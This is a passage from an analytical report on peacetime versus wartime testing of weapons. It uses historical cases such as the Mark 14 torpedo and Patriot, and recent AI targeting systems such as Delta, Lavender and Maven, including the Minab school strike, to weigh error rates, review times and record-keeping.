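The two-state illustration shows a further limit on what commanders can achieve by refusing bad weapons. If half of a state's units leave the new drone in its crate, the advantage of fielding early falls from 10 to 5. The expected loss also falls by half, from 6 to 3, because unused drones don't fail in combat. Refusal therefore reduces the harm from a race, but the state still gains by fielding early because the advantage exceeds the expected loss.

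### Evidence that would separate a race from the rhetoric of one

Officials and companies have reasons to talk about a race whether or not there is one. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines how such talk is used to argue against regulating AI. The argument is that any month gained over the rival adds more to national security than the lost safety takes away. Abiri replies that this holds only if the lead lasts, regulation slows development, and going faster makes the country safer on balance. He doubts all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which suggests that leads are short. That comparison concerns AI systems in general, and a lead in weapons may last longer because it also depends on factories and trained troops. Abiri's point that companies want less oversight and politicians want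 a simple story applies more directly to military AI, because it means that a reference to China doesn't prove that China was the reason for a decision.

The timing of cuts to testing would help show whether rivalry caused them. If it did, a government would shorten its trials after learning of a rival's progress, and might lengthen them again if the rival fell behind. If the schedule follows budget years and elections, the causes are probably domestic. The cut to the Pentagon's operational test office appears to have a domestic cause, since Hegseth justified it as a saving. Similar cuts to testing for systems that have no foreign competitor would also suggest a domestic cause.

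Test records would be even better evidence. The Osprey investigators were able to compare 103 planned tests with 33 completed ones and ask why the other 70 had not taken place. The same comparison for autonomous weapons, with the written reason for each cancelled trial, would show whether testing was shrinking and whether anyone had mentioned a rival at the time. Budgets could show whether money for tests was growing along with money for drones, but little of this information is public.

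Evidence is also needed about China, because there is no public record of whether its forces have cut trials in response to something the Americans did. Kempkey and colleagues say it is still open whether the great powers are reacting to each other or merely modernising at the same time. They think that wars such as the one in Ukraine are likely to intensify the competition, but they are less sure how much. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although a country that is not in that race could still hurry to field autonomous drones.

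American talk of a race could help start one. In the version of the game where fear matters, China would field early if its planners believed the chance of the United States doing so was better than one in three, and they judge that chance partly from speeches by American officials. Scharre therefore advised governments to stop announcing an arms race and to spend visibly on testing. Such spending is a costly signal, one that a state is unlikely to send unless it is sincere, because a state that planned to skip its tests would have little use for expensive test sites. The AI test range proposed in NSPM-11 could be such a signal if Congress funds it.

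## Weapons built in peacetime and their first use in combat

Governments publish few test records for today's autonomous weapons, but historians and official inquiries have traced some older weapons from their first peacetime trials to their first failures in combat. None of these weapons used modern AI, but all relied on sensors and automatic mechanisms whose faults the crew could not easily see. The questions for each weapon are whether there was time to test it, whether people used that time, whether the tests resembled combat, and how long the faults took to correct.

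### The Mark 14 torpedo

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, its newest submarine torpedo was the Mark 14. Thicker armour had made large warships hard to sink by hitting their sides, so the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for weapons, wanted a torpedo that would explode beneath a ship and break its keel. The exploder, the device that sets off the warhead, would sense the ship's magnetic field. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the bureau ordered work on the exploder on 30 June 1922, so it had more than 19 years before the country entered the war.

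The Navy spent hardly any of that time on live tests. In 1926 its torpedo station at Newport fired two torpedoes of an older type with the experimental exploder, and one failed. These were the exploder's only live tests, according to The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*. With one failure in two shots, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 1% to 99%.

In *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, the naval historian Cox (2017) explains that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war. Each one cost about $160,000 in today's money, the bureau's budget was small, and factories couldn't make enough of them. Testers instead used torpedoes with dummy warheads and an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor. They counted a test as a success if the torpedo passed under the target. They assumed the exploder would work, and these tests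 could not have shown otherwise.

The Mark 14 torpedo's faults were common enough to show up in a few tests, whereas measuring a rare fault takes thousands of trials. If half of all torpedoes fail, the chance that ten in a row will work is about 1 in 1,000. Ten live shots, costing $1.6 million in today's money, would almost certainly have revealed a problem. The Pacific Fleet's submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, worth about $130 million, before the Navy confirmed the first fault.

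Captains noticed the problem within weeks. On 24 December 1941 the captain of USS Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four ships, the last four from a textbook position, and none hit. The bureau blamed the captains because the torpedo had passed its tests. But according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, tests in October 1941 had already suggested that the torpedo ran too deep, and nobody had told the submarine commands.

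| Fault | Effect | What hid it | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth control | Torpedo ran 10 to 11 feet deeper than set | Misses looked like bad aim or a failed exploder | Confirmed in August 1942; captains then set shallower depths |
| Magnetic exploder | Exploded too early, or not at all | Many torpedoes ran too deep to test it properly | Switched off from 24 June 1943 |
| Contact exploder | Often failed when the torpedo struck a hull | Early explosions kept many torpedoes from reaching a hull | Fixed in September 1943 |
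| Steering | Some torpedoes circled back towards the submarine | It was rarer than the other faults | Never completely solved |

A torpedo set to pass five feet beneath a freighter would actually pass about 15 feet beneath it, perhaps too far away for the magnetic sensor to set it off. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who took command of the submarines in the Southwest Pacific in June 1942, found the depth fault by having torpedoes fired into nets. According to the Naval Submarine League, he risked his career by testing them without specific approval.

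Once captains set their torpedoes shallower, many more exploded early. On 9 April 1943 the captain of USS Tunney fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from short range. Seven would have hit, but they exploded too soon and only lightly damaged one carrier. Lockwood, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, got permission to switch off the magnetic sensor. The torpedoes now had to strike a hull to explode, and many that did were duds. His staff dropped detonators from a height and fired torpedoes into cliffs, and found that the best-aimed shots, which hit at 90 degrees, were the most likely to fail. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, dates the final repair to September 1943, 21 months after the United States entered the war.

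Combat reports were a poor guide to the torpedoes' faults, partly because captains had reasons to hide what they did. Some switched off the magnetic sensor against orders, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. An army that plans to test drones in combat would also depend on reports from people who may have reasons to hide what they did.

The tests that settled the questions about the Mark 14 torpedo needed only a net, a cliff and some live torpedoes, so the Navy could have done them in 1935. The Mark 14 is therefore good evidence that peace can provide enough time for testing, but also that a peacetime organisation may not use it.

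Untested rules for using a weapon can also do harm. The Mark 13, a torpedo dropped from aircraft, often broke when it hit the water, so the Navy restricted pilots to low, slow drops. At Midway in June 1942, the Japanese shot down nearly every American torpedo bomber, and none scored a hit. Tests after the battle found that the angle at which the torpedo hit the water mattered more than speed or height. Low, slow drops made the angle worse, so the restrictions had damaged more torpedoes as well as putting pilots in more danger.

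### Japan's tests of its own torpedo

Japan had the same two decades and used them much better. Its navy expected to fight a larger American fleet and planned to wear it down with night torpedo attacks. The Type 93 torpedo ran on compressed oxygen, which gave it very long range but could blow up the ship carrying it. Development lasted from the early 1920s until 1935 and included several accidental explosions, according to Cox. Japanese crews fired live torpedoes at target ships and trained at night despite the danger. The US Navy had cut back realistic night training after seven of its destroyers ran aground during an exercise in 1923.

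During the war, Type 93s sank seven American cruisers and nine destroyers, among other ships, and killed more than 3,100 American sailors. Testing and a simpler design both contributed to this record. The Type 93 exploded on contact and relied on a huge warhead, so it had no magnetic sensor to go wrong. The simpler exploder also made the weapon easier to test.

Japanese planners feared a stronger enemy, and they tested the Type 93 torpedo more because their whole plan depended on it. In the two-state illustration, by contrast, rivalry led the states to cut their trials. American planners underestimated their rival, which is the opposite of the mistake that drives a race. In 1940 an informant described the Type 93 to the US naval attaché in Tokyo, but the Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report because it didn't believe Japan could build a better torpedo than the Bureau's own.

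### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, entered service in 1984. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so in that mode it is an autonomous weapon system.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because they were planning for nuclear war, but Patriot had to work much lower, where friendly aircraft fly. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, thought automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. In its first instructions, the Army told crews not to use it.

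That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception. Crews switched to automatic, and the Army was very pleased with the results. But there had been warnings. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that Patriots had fired at false targets. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. The Register (2004) reported that congressional auditors blamed a software fault. A tiny timing error grew as the computer ran, and the battery had been running for about 100 hours. A trial lasting a few hours would not have revealed the problem. Engineers had already written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

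In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army against relying on automatic mode, and he says that nobody acted on it. Later operational tests found that Patriot sometimes mistook one kind of flying object for another. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that developers did not fully correct this fault and that the crews' training did not cover it. The Army also shortened the training and used less experienced crews. Patriot's testers, unlike the Mark 14's, found a serious fault in peacetime, but the Army went to war before it was fully corrected.

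### The two shootdowns in 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The object was actually a British Tornado jet descending to its base. The crew fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both men aboard.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The battery's computer used a description of anti-radiation missiles that covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and was broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification signal, and its communications equipment was still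 on its way from the United States. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system.

The ministry says the crew had about a minute to decide, and the computer would probably have changed its classification if they had waited. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. A crew could make a useful check in a minute but probably not in ten seconds.

After this, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a missile could launch. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley later attributed the report to radar interference, while the official summary reposted by the AI Incident Database says that the battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher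 fired. The missile hit the F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The standby rule was at most 11 days old. It worked only if the officer remembered how two settings would combine, a problem that one rehearsal might have revealed. Safeguards need testing as much as weapons do, and commanders who invent them during a war have little time to test them.

### Trust and the arithmetic of friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot largely operated automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this would suit a heavy missile attack. But Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in a month, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

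Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 1 in 20,500. To show in advance that the rate was lower, testers would have needed about 61,000 flights past Patriot batteries without a mistake, 1.5 times as many as in the whole campaign. Yet the two mistakes made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units. When nearly every aircraft in the sky is friendly, a system can be right about almost all the aircraft it detects and still be wrong in almost a fifth of its attacks. An autonomous drone would have the same difficulty in a town with 4,000 civilian vehicles for every tank.

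The error was too rare to measure on any test range, but testers didn't need an exact rate to know that something was wrong. The main identification system had also performed badly in many training exercises, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Kane and Chaudhry write that the board found operators had no way to question their sensor data. That goes further than the board's public summary, though the full report is classified.

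An Army briefing described by *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)

The quickest correction was to restrict the weapon's use. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Better software and training took far longer. According to Hawley, mistaken shootdowns like those of 2003 were still far too frequent when the Army tested new software in 2006. The crews arrived badly prepared, and testers changed the test events to suit them. Congressional auditors call this a "hollow test", one that is carried out but from which little is learned. Programme managers had to submit a plan for correcting faults in equipment, but nobody had to submit one for faults in training. In 2017 Hawley wrote that mistaken shootdowns still occurred in operational tests.

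Hawley had predicted the trouble, so he has some interest in being proved right, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and trust. He also criticizes his own profession, whose specialists assessed Patriot for 20 years without raising either problem in their reports.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Unlike Patriot's crews, who trusted a computer that was wrong, the ship's crew misread correct information from their computer and mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

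The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. It mainly blamed the crew's misreading of the data under stress. The system's recordings support that conclusion, since they showed the airliner climbing, though the conclusion also suited the Navy, which was buying more Aegis ships. The display didn't make the crew's task easy, because it gave altitude as a number and an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

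Engineers could have tested the radar for years without finding this weakness, because the altitude it reported was correct. To find it, they would have needed a test with a stressed crew, a surface battle and an airliner on the screen. Hawley lists the Vincennes among several well-known accidents that Patriot's assessments never mentioned, although Patriot had much in common with the ship's Aegis system.

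A crew needs to know when the machine is likely to be wrong. Together, the cases suggest that a simple rule to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, is no substitute for that knowledge. Only tests of the crew and the machine together can show whether the crew has it.

### Patriot against missiles

Patriot performed much better in 2003 at its main task, defending against ballistic missiles. Its crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. American policy can exempt this kind of defence from the senior review.

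Intercepting ballistic missiles is a task that suits peacetime testing. A ballistic missile follows a path that depends mostly on physics, so a target missile over a test range behaves much like an enemy one, and testers can see whether the interceptor hit it. The task also changed slowly enough that one year's test results were still useful the next. The Army's missile defense system improved both because the Army had 12 years to work on it between the two wars with Iraq and because engineers had learned from the first war what needed work.

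Nine successes are a small sample. Even if all nine were certain, they would rule out only a failure rate above 28%. The Iraqi missiles were also slower than the Scuds of 1991 and didn't break up in flight. The successes are evidence only about this narrow task, and Patriot did worse outside it, both against low-flying cruise missiles and among friendly aircraft.

### Rosen on innovation in peace and war

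In *Winning the Next War*, the political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen argues that armed forces learn differently in peace and war. He attributes peacetime innovation to analysis and the politics of promotion. Respected senior officers decide that the next war will be different and create careers for younger officers who practise the new way of fighting, a process that can take decades. In wartime, urgency and poor information limit what commanders can change. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), which examines whether Rosen was wrong, summarises his view as war favouring adaptation over major innovation.

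Rosen's account implies that good testing requires more than time. Someone senior has to want it, and officers who find faults must still have a future in the service. Lockwood risked his career by testing a torpedo in the middle of a war. A peacetime officer who asked to blow up expensive torpedoes would have had even less support.

War provides a real enemy and a strong reason to fix what doesn't work, but its results are hard to interpret. A submarine captain who came home without sinking anything might have been timid, unlucky or armed with bad torpedoes. The Navy removed some captains before it had tested the torpedoes properly. Peacetime is better for building test ranges, training testers and giving them authority, because all of these take years. Once they are in place, a military can make smaller corrections during a war.

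However, weapons can be tested carefully even under wartime pressure. The Submarine Review contrasts the torpedo exploder with the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell when it comes near an aircraft. During the war, the Navy tested that fuze against target drones before relying on it in combat.

### Lessons for software that changes every few months

These cases cannot show how often peacetime testing fails, because failures are better recorded than successes. Deaths lead to inquiries, and historians write about scandals. A weapon that works as expected gets much less attention, and one that testers stopped before fielding may get none. The American and British governments also published much of the evidence on these cases, while other countries' failures may remain secret.

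The Mark 14's main lesson applies to AI almost unchanged. Testers should test the complete weapon on a realistic target and not treat a substitute measure as success, such as a torpedo passing under a ship. A drone's accuracy on stored photographs is a similar substitute. Faults can hide one another in software too, so correcting one may expose the next.

Software is easier to repair than a torpedo because one update can reach a whole fleet in a day. But finding the Mark 14's faults took most of the 21 months, even though the faults stayed the same. If the torpedo had run on software that its supplier replaced every three months, investigators would have had to examine seven versions in that time. An update can also introduce a new fault into every weapon at once.

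Patriot's success against missiles is the hardest result to apply to newer systems. Kane and Chaudhry point out that Patriot was a mature, narrow system with decades of testing, while the large language models now entering military use are neither mature nor narrow. A small interceptor that only attacks drones near a base is more like Patriot, especially if its software rarely changes. Frequently updated systems need repeated tests, but the Pentagon's operational test office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list since Hegseth halved its staff.

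Crews would also have to keep relearning when to trust the system. Hawley argues that they should build trust gradually, through experience of where a system works and where it fails. Each update makes some of that experience out of date. For example, a crew that has learned over six months that its drone confuses ambulances with trucks at dusk may not know that the new version does so at noon.

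## AI systems fielded during wars

Ukraine, Israel and the United States have all used AI in recent wars, and each had some of the software before the fighting began. Once at war, the developers had more users, more data and a reason to hurry. It is harder to establish which checks the armed forces dropped, because much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials or from the organisations that run the systems.

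### Delta in Ukraine

Delta puts reports from drones, satellites and other sensors on a shared map for Ukrainian commanders. The CSIS analysts traced it to a map that volunteers made in 2016. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, describes it as a top-down programme sponsored by NATO and backed by Ukraine's defence ministry. Both accounts may be right about different years. Either way, Delta existed before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, but its developers never worked in peacetime, because fighting in the Donbas had begun in 2014.

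After the invasion, according to Kreps, developers changed the system while units were using it in battle. They added automatic target recognition and tools for combining data from different sensors, and updates arrived in days rather than months. That leaves little time for testing. At 20 trials a day, developers could run 100 trials in five days, and even if an update passed them all, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Testing would have to start over with the next update. Soldiers might tolerate that failure rate in a map display they can compare with what they see, but it could be disastrous in software that labels targets. Kreps gives no error rate for Delta's target recognition.

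Formal approval of unmanned systems sped up too, to as little as two weeks.

Soldiers also adopted some tools without any approval, coordinating attacks early in the war through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient. Both apps encrypt messages but still leaked metadata, such as who was in contact with whom. The government banned Telegram on state-issued devices only in September 2024, about two and a half years after the invasion, and warned that Russian forces could use the app to adjust missile strikes. Ukraine could add a missing feature to Delta within days but took years to deal with a security weakness. One likely reason is that soldiers complain immediately about a missing feature, while a unit hit by a missile may never learn that a phone gave away its position.

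### Why people still fly most drones

Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of unmanned systems a year. Most are first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Many are now semi-autonomous, typically using AI to stay on a vehicle the pilot has chosen if jamming cuts the radio link near the end of the flight. Steckler found that most are still only as effective as their pilots.

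Ukraine's best-known use of AI in drones is probably Operation Spider's Web, its June 2025 attack on bomber bases deep inside Russia. Kreps writes that AI-assisted coordination of the drones went from prototype to battlefield within a single campaign. She does not explain how much of the work the AI did, so the operation is better evidence that military AI can be fielded quickly than that the drones operated autonomously.

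Jamming is the main military reason for wanting more autonomy, because a drone that navigates and decides for itself doesn't need a radio link. But wartime pressure has also led a growing number of units to a simpler remedy that preserves human control. They connect the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect.

The technical obstacles are also considerable. A drone that chose its own targets at the front would have to tell a working tank from a destroyed one, and a soldier from a civilian. Models that can reason about a scene are far too slow for battle. Cameras can replace GPS for navigation, but they work badly in poor visibility, and small, cheap drones can't carry all the sensors that would help.

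Ukraine has been fighting for survival for more than four years, has a strong reason to want autonomous drones, and approves new equipment quickly, but people still fly most of its drones. War may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient to bring autonomous weapons into wide use, at least while the technology remains this limited.

### Lavender in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used at least two systems that reportedly suggested targets in Gaza. Gospel suggested buildings, and Lavender suggested people. Public reporting does not establish how either system works, though experts think that Gospel draws on drone video, intercepted communications, surveillance and patterns of behaviour, according to Kreps.

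The best-known figures on Lavender come from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. The investigation relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. As Kane and Chaudhry summarise it, the system flagged some 37,000 people as suspected militants, officers estimated that 10% of the flags were wrong, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision.

The officers said that before the war, the military had marked only senior militants for this kind of attack, after a long investigation of each one. They said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names from Lavender and judged about 90% of them correct, after which commanders approved Lavender for large-scale use.

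The Israeli military disputes much of this. In its published reply, it denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a database can rank names and an analyst can then check them. They differ mainly on whether that check was meaningful. The military has not published its error rate or review times, which could help settle the matter.

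If the reported figures are right, they imply:

wrong flags = 37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

total review time = 37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

At 20 seconds a name, one person working eight hours a day could have finished the whole review in 26 days. Fifty analysts spending ten minutes on each name would have needed about 15 days. Ten minutes might still be too little to establish whether someone is a militant, but if the military did spend only 20 seconds on each name, it appears to have done so by choice.

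The figure of 3,700 is uncertain even if the officers told the truth. If the sample contained 300 names and 30 were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly have been between 7% and 14%, or about 2,500 to 5,200 wrong flags. The figure counts wrong flags rather than deaths, and nobody outside the military knows how many of the people Lavender flagged by mistake its forces attacked. The 10% also excludes bystanders who died in attacks on people the system had identified correctly.

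Gaza had more than two million inhabitants, so 3,700 wrong flags would be fewer than one person in 500. On that basis, a developer could honestly call Lavender very accurate, as with Patriot in 2003, although the 10% error rate among the people on the list matters more to them.

The reported sample also suggests that armies at war sometimes test their systems. If the officers' account is accurate, the military measured the error rate before it expanded the system's use, and then accepted the result. No public rule set a maximum error rate, and the American directive on autonomous weapons doesn't set one either. More time for testing would have produced a more precise estimate, but it would not have made anyone reject a rate of 10%.

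Requiring a minimum review time might not help much either. ARI, a US group that campaigns on AI policy, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. It argues that operators without a few seconds to think become a rubber stamp. The 20 seconds reported for Lavender is four times that minimum. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a minimum time does not guarantee careful review. Reviewers also need information that the machine did not use, because someone who looks at the same data will often repeat its mistake.

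### Maven before the war with Iran

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017, when the United States was fighting insurgents and terrorist groups in several countries but was not in a major war. Its chief, Drew Cukor, was a Marine colonel and intelligence officer who had been infuriated in Iraq and Afghanistan that he couldn't get basic records about roadside bombs from paper files and old software. Katrina Manson told Hendrix that Cukor drove his staff as if he were still at war. He told them not to break the law but minded less if they broke policy, and they cut corners where they could. Pressure to get round the Pentagon's checks was therefore part of the programme from the start.

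Google worked on the project first but left in 2018 after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then spent about six months on a pilot version of what became the Maven Smart System. Maven's image-recognition software was improving slowly. In Somalia, where analysts had at first stopped using it, the software eventually spotted a person hiding in bushes whom they had all missed. That persuaded some sceptics, though Manson describes the software as "extremely shonky" for years afterwards.

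The current system combines data that staff once had to gather from separate screens and printouts. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that image-recognition software marks possible targets with a yellow box on live video. The user selects one, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack, and watches the result. Cukor said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If commanders let them spend the time saved on analysis, faster software could lead to more careful targeting.

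But commanders can also use the saving to attack more targets or employ fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an American targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in 2003, which left far fewer people to notice a mistake.

Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude, Anthropic's large language model, to classified networks. In Maven, such a model can answer questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and help staff draft courses of action. By May 2025, nine months before the war with Iran, Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users.

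### Thirty-eight days in Iran

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. According to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), a spokesman for Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed that AI tools did the first screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. He declined to name the tools, but people familiar with the operations said they included Maven and Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*.

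| Claim about the war | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI tools screened data for American operations | Central Command, on the record |
| The tools included Maven and Claude | Unnamed people familiar with the operations |
| About 1,000 targets in the first day and 13,000 strikes in 38 days | American military figures |
| Maven raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000 | An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency |
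| Some staff relied too heavily on AI before the Minab strike | Unnamed officials describing an unreleased investigation |
| The share of Maven's identifications that were wrong | No public figure |

The strike figures do not show how much of the speed came from AI. As Manson told Hendrix, the United States could have hit 1,000 targets in a day for other reasons. It chose when to start, so staff could prepare the first day's target list in advance, and it had plenty of aircraft and missiles.

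The pace also slowed after the first day. If American forces hit 1,000 targets on day one and 13,000 in all, they averaged about 324 a day for the other 37 days. At 5,000 a day, Maven's users could in theory have processed all 13,000 in less than three days. For most of the war, the supply of targets probably did not limit the number of strikes, and commanders could have reviewed them more slowly. Speed still mattered for targets that move, such as missile launchers, but there was little reason to rush the review of a building that had stood for years.

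According to Kane and Chaudhry, intelligence officials have publicly adopted the goal of using Maven to speed up targeting to 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour. If 20 people worked in parallel, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is more than Lavender's reviewers reportedly had, but in that time each person would have to check the target's identity, assess the danger to civilians and complete the legal review.

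Steckler doubts that these numbers measure success. He compares them with the hundreds of thousands of sorties in Vietnam and observes that it was hard to achieve good strategic results by bombarding Iran. A count of targets also includes mistakes.

The war began during a dispute over the software. Around the time of the first strikes, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not lift its limits on how the military could use Claude. He gave contractors six months to stop working with the company. On 1 May, the Pentagon expanded the list of AI companies allowed on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. The dispute matters for testing because a record of Claude's mistakes in March would be little help in predicting a different model's mistakes in September, so staff would have to learn the new model's weaknesses during the war.

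### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts differ, and in March TRT World put the total at 175.

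The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show a wall separating it from the compound by 2017, and painted walls, a football pitch and play markings in 2018. American databases still listed it as a military site. In 2019 an analyst reportedly noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting.

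In August, Kane and Chaudhry concluded that the evidence pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, not to a discrete AI error. That is still the best explanation of how the school got onto the list. No public evidence suggests that image-recognition software labelled the school a barracks. The wrong label was years old, and staff entered it into Maven along with the other potential targets.

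In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation told reporters more about why nobody caught the error. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming first day, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the preparation of target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars. Some people at Central Command expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not explain why they expected this.

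These accounts come from unnamed people who worked on the investigation, and outsiders can't check them against the report until the Pentagon releases it. Palantir, which has an interest in denying fault, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. Software can work as designed, as the system on USS Vincennes did, while its users believe it does something else, so both accounts can be true.

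A simple test could have exposed the misunderstanding. Before the war, testers could have put 50 outdated records into a practice target list, including a few former military buildings that had become schools or clinics, and counted how many the staff caught. If the staff had been relying on a check that Maven did not perform, they would probably have missed most of the outdated records. The Pentagon had almost nine years between the start of Maven and the strike to run such a test, which takes only a few days and requires no enemy or ammunition.

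Before the Iran war, Hegseth had also cut several teams working to prevent civilian harm by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. The Biden administration had built up these teams after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. None of them reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not mandatory, but it had become routine. The Los Angeles Times reported that it is unclear whether a review would have saved the school, though the teams' work included mapping civilians around a target and the school operated openly.

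United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. As of early December, the Pentagon is not known to have published its own findings, although officials say its report has been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. The published report could still change this account, particularly on what Maven displayed and who looked at it.

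### Combat as a test

People who favour testing in combat can point to Delta, whose developers could respond to soldiers' reports within days. Maven also improved because of the war in Ukraine, although the United States was not fighting in it.

Palantir also improved Maven after Minab, adding a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Supporters of combat testing have this kind of rapid correction in mind, but it came after more than 150 people had died. Targeting experts have suggested an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps, NDTV reported. Engineers could have devised, built and tried such a check in peacetime.

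Combat also provides much better feedback on missed targets than on wrong ones, which a crew may record as successes. Minab became an international scandal because the missiles hit a school full of children. Investigators might never hear about a strike that killed one misidentified man in a house, and the software's developers would learn nothing from it. Over time, combat testing should therefore make a system better at destroying what its users want to destroy, but errors that hurt only civilians may persist.

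The lack of records makes this worse. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct. By the definition used here, the campaign therefore did not test Maven's accuracy, however much experience its users gained. Kreps proposes recording the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence for every AI recommendation, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. She points out that commanders also need these records, because they have to trace a mistake before they can correct it.

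Analysts who had no part in the targeting could estimate the error rate by examining a random sample of the 13,000 strikes, though too late to help the people in those strikes. If the rate were about 10%, a sample of 300 would be enough to estimate it to within three or four percentage points. The hard part would be establishing what each missile had hit, because the United States has few people on the ground in Iran, but satellite images, news reports and witnesses would settle many cases, as they did in Minab.

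Official secrecy also limits what others can learn. The military delayed an intelligence review tied to the Minab strike, according to a CNN report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Palantir could change its software without waiting for that review, but allied forces that use Maven and officials who approve similar systems need an account of what went wrong.

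Rival states may learn from these wars anyway, even without fighting in them. Kempkey and colleagues describe smaller wars as testing grounds for the great powers and say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge from the battlefield. A country at peace is more likely to learn which weapons work than how often they strike the wrong target, because whether a weapon works is visible on the battlefield.

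An army should treat combat as the last stage of testing and should not use it to discover faults that it could find with a practice target list. For software that selects people or buildings, the case for combat testing also depends on keeping records, and no usable records are publicly known from any of these three wars.

### Whether only war brings AI systems into use

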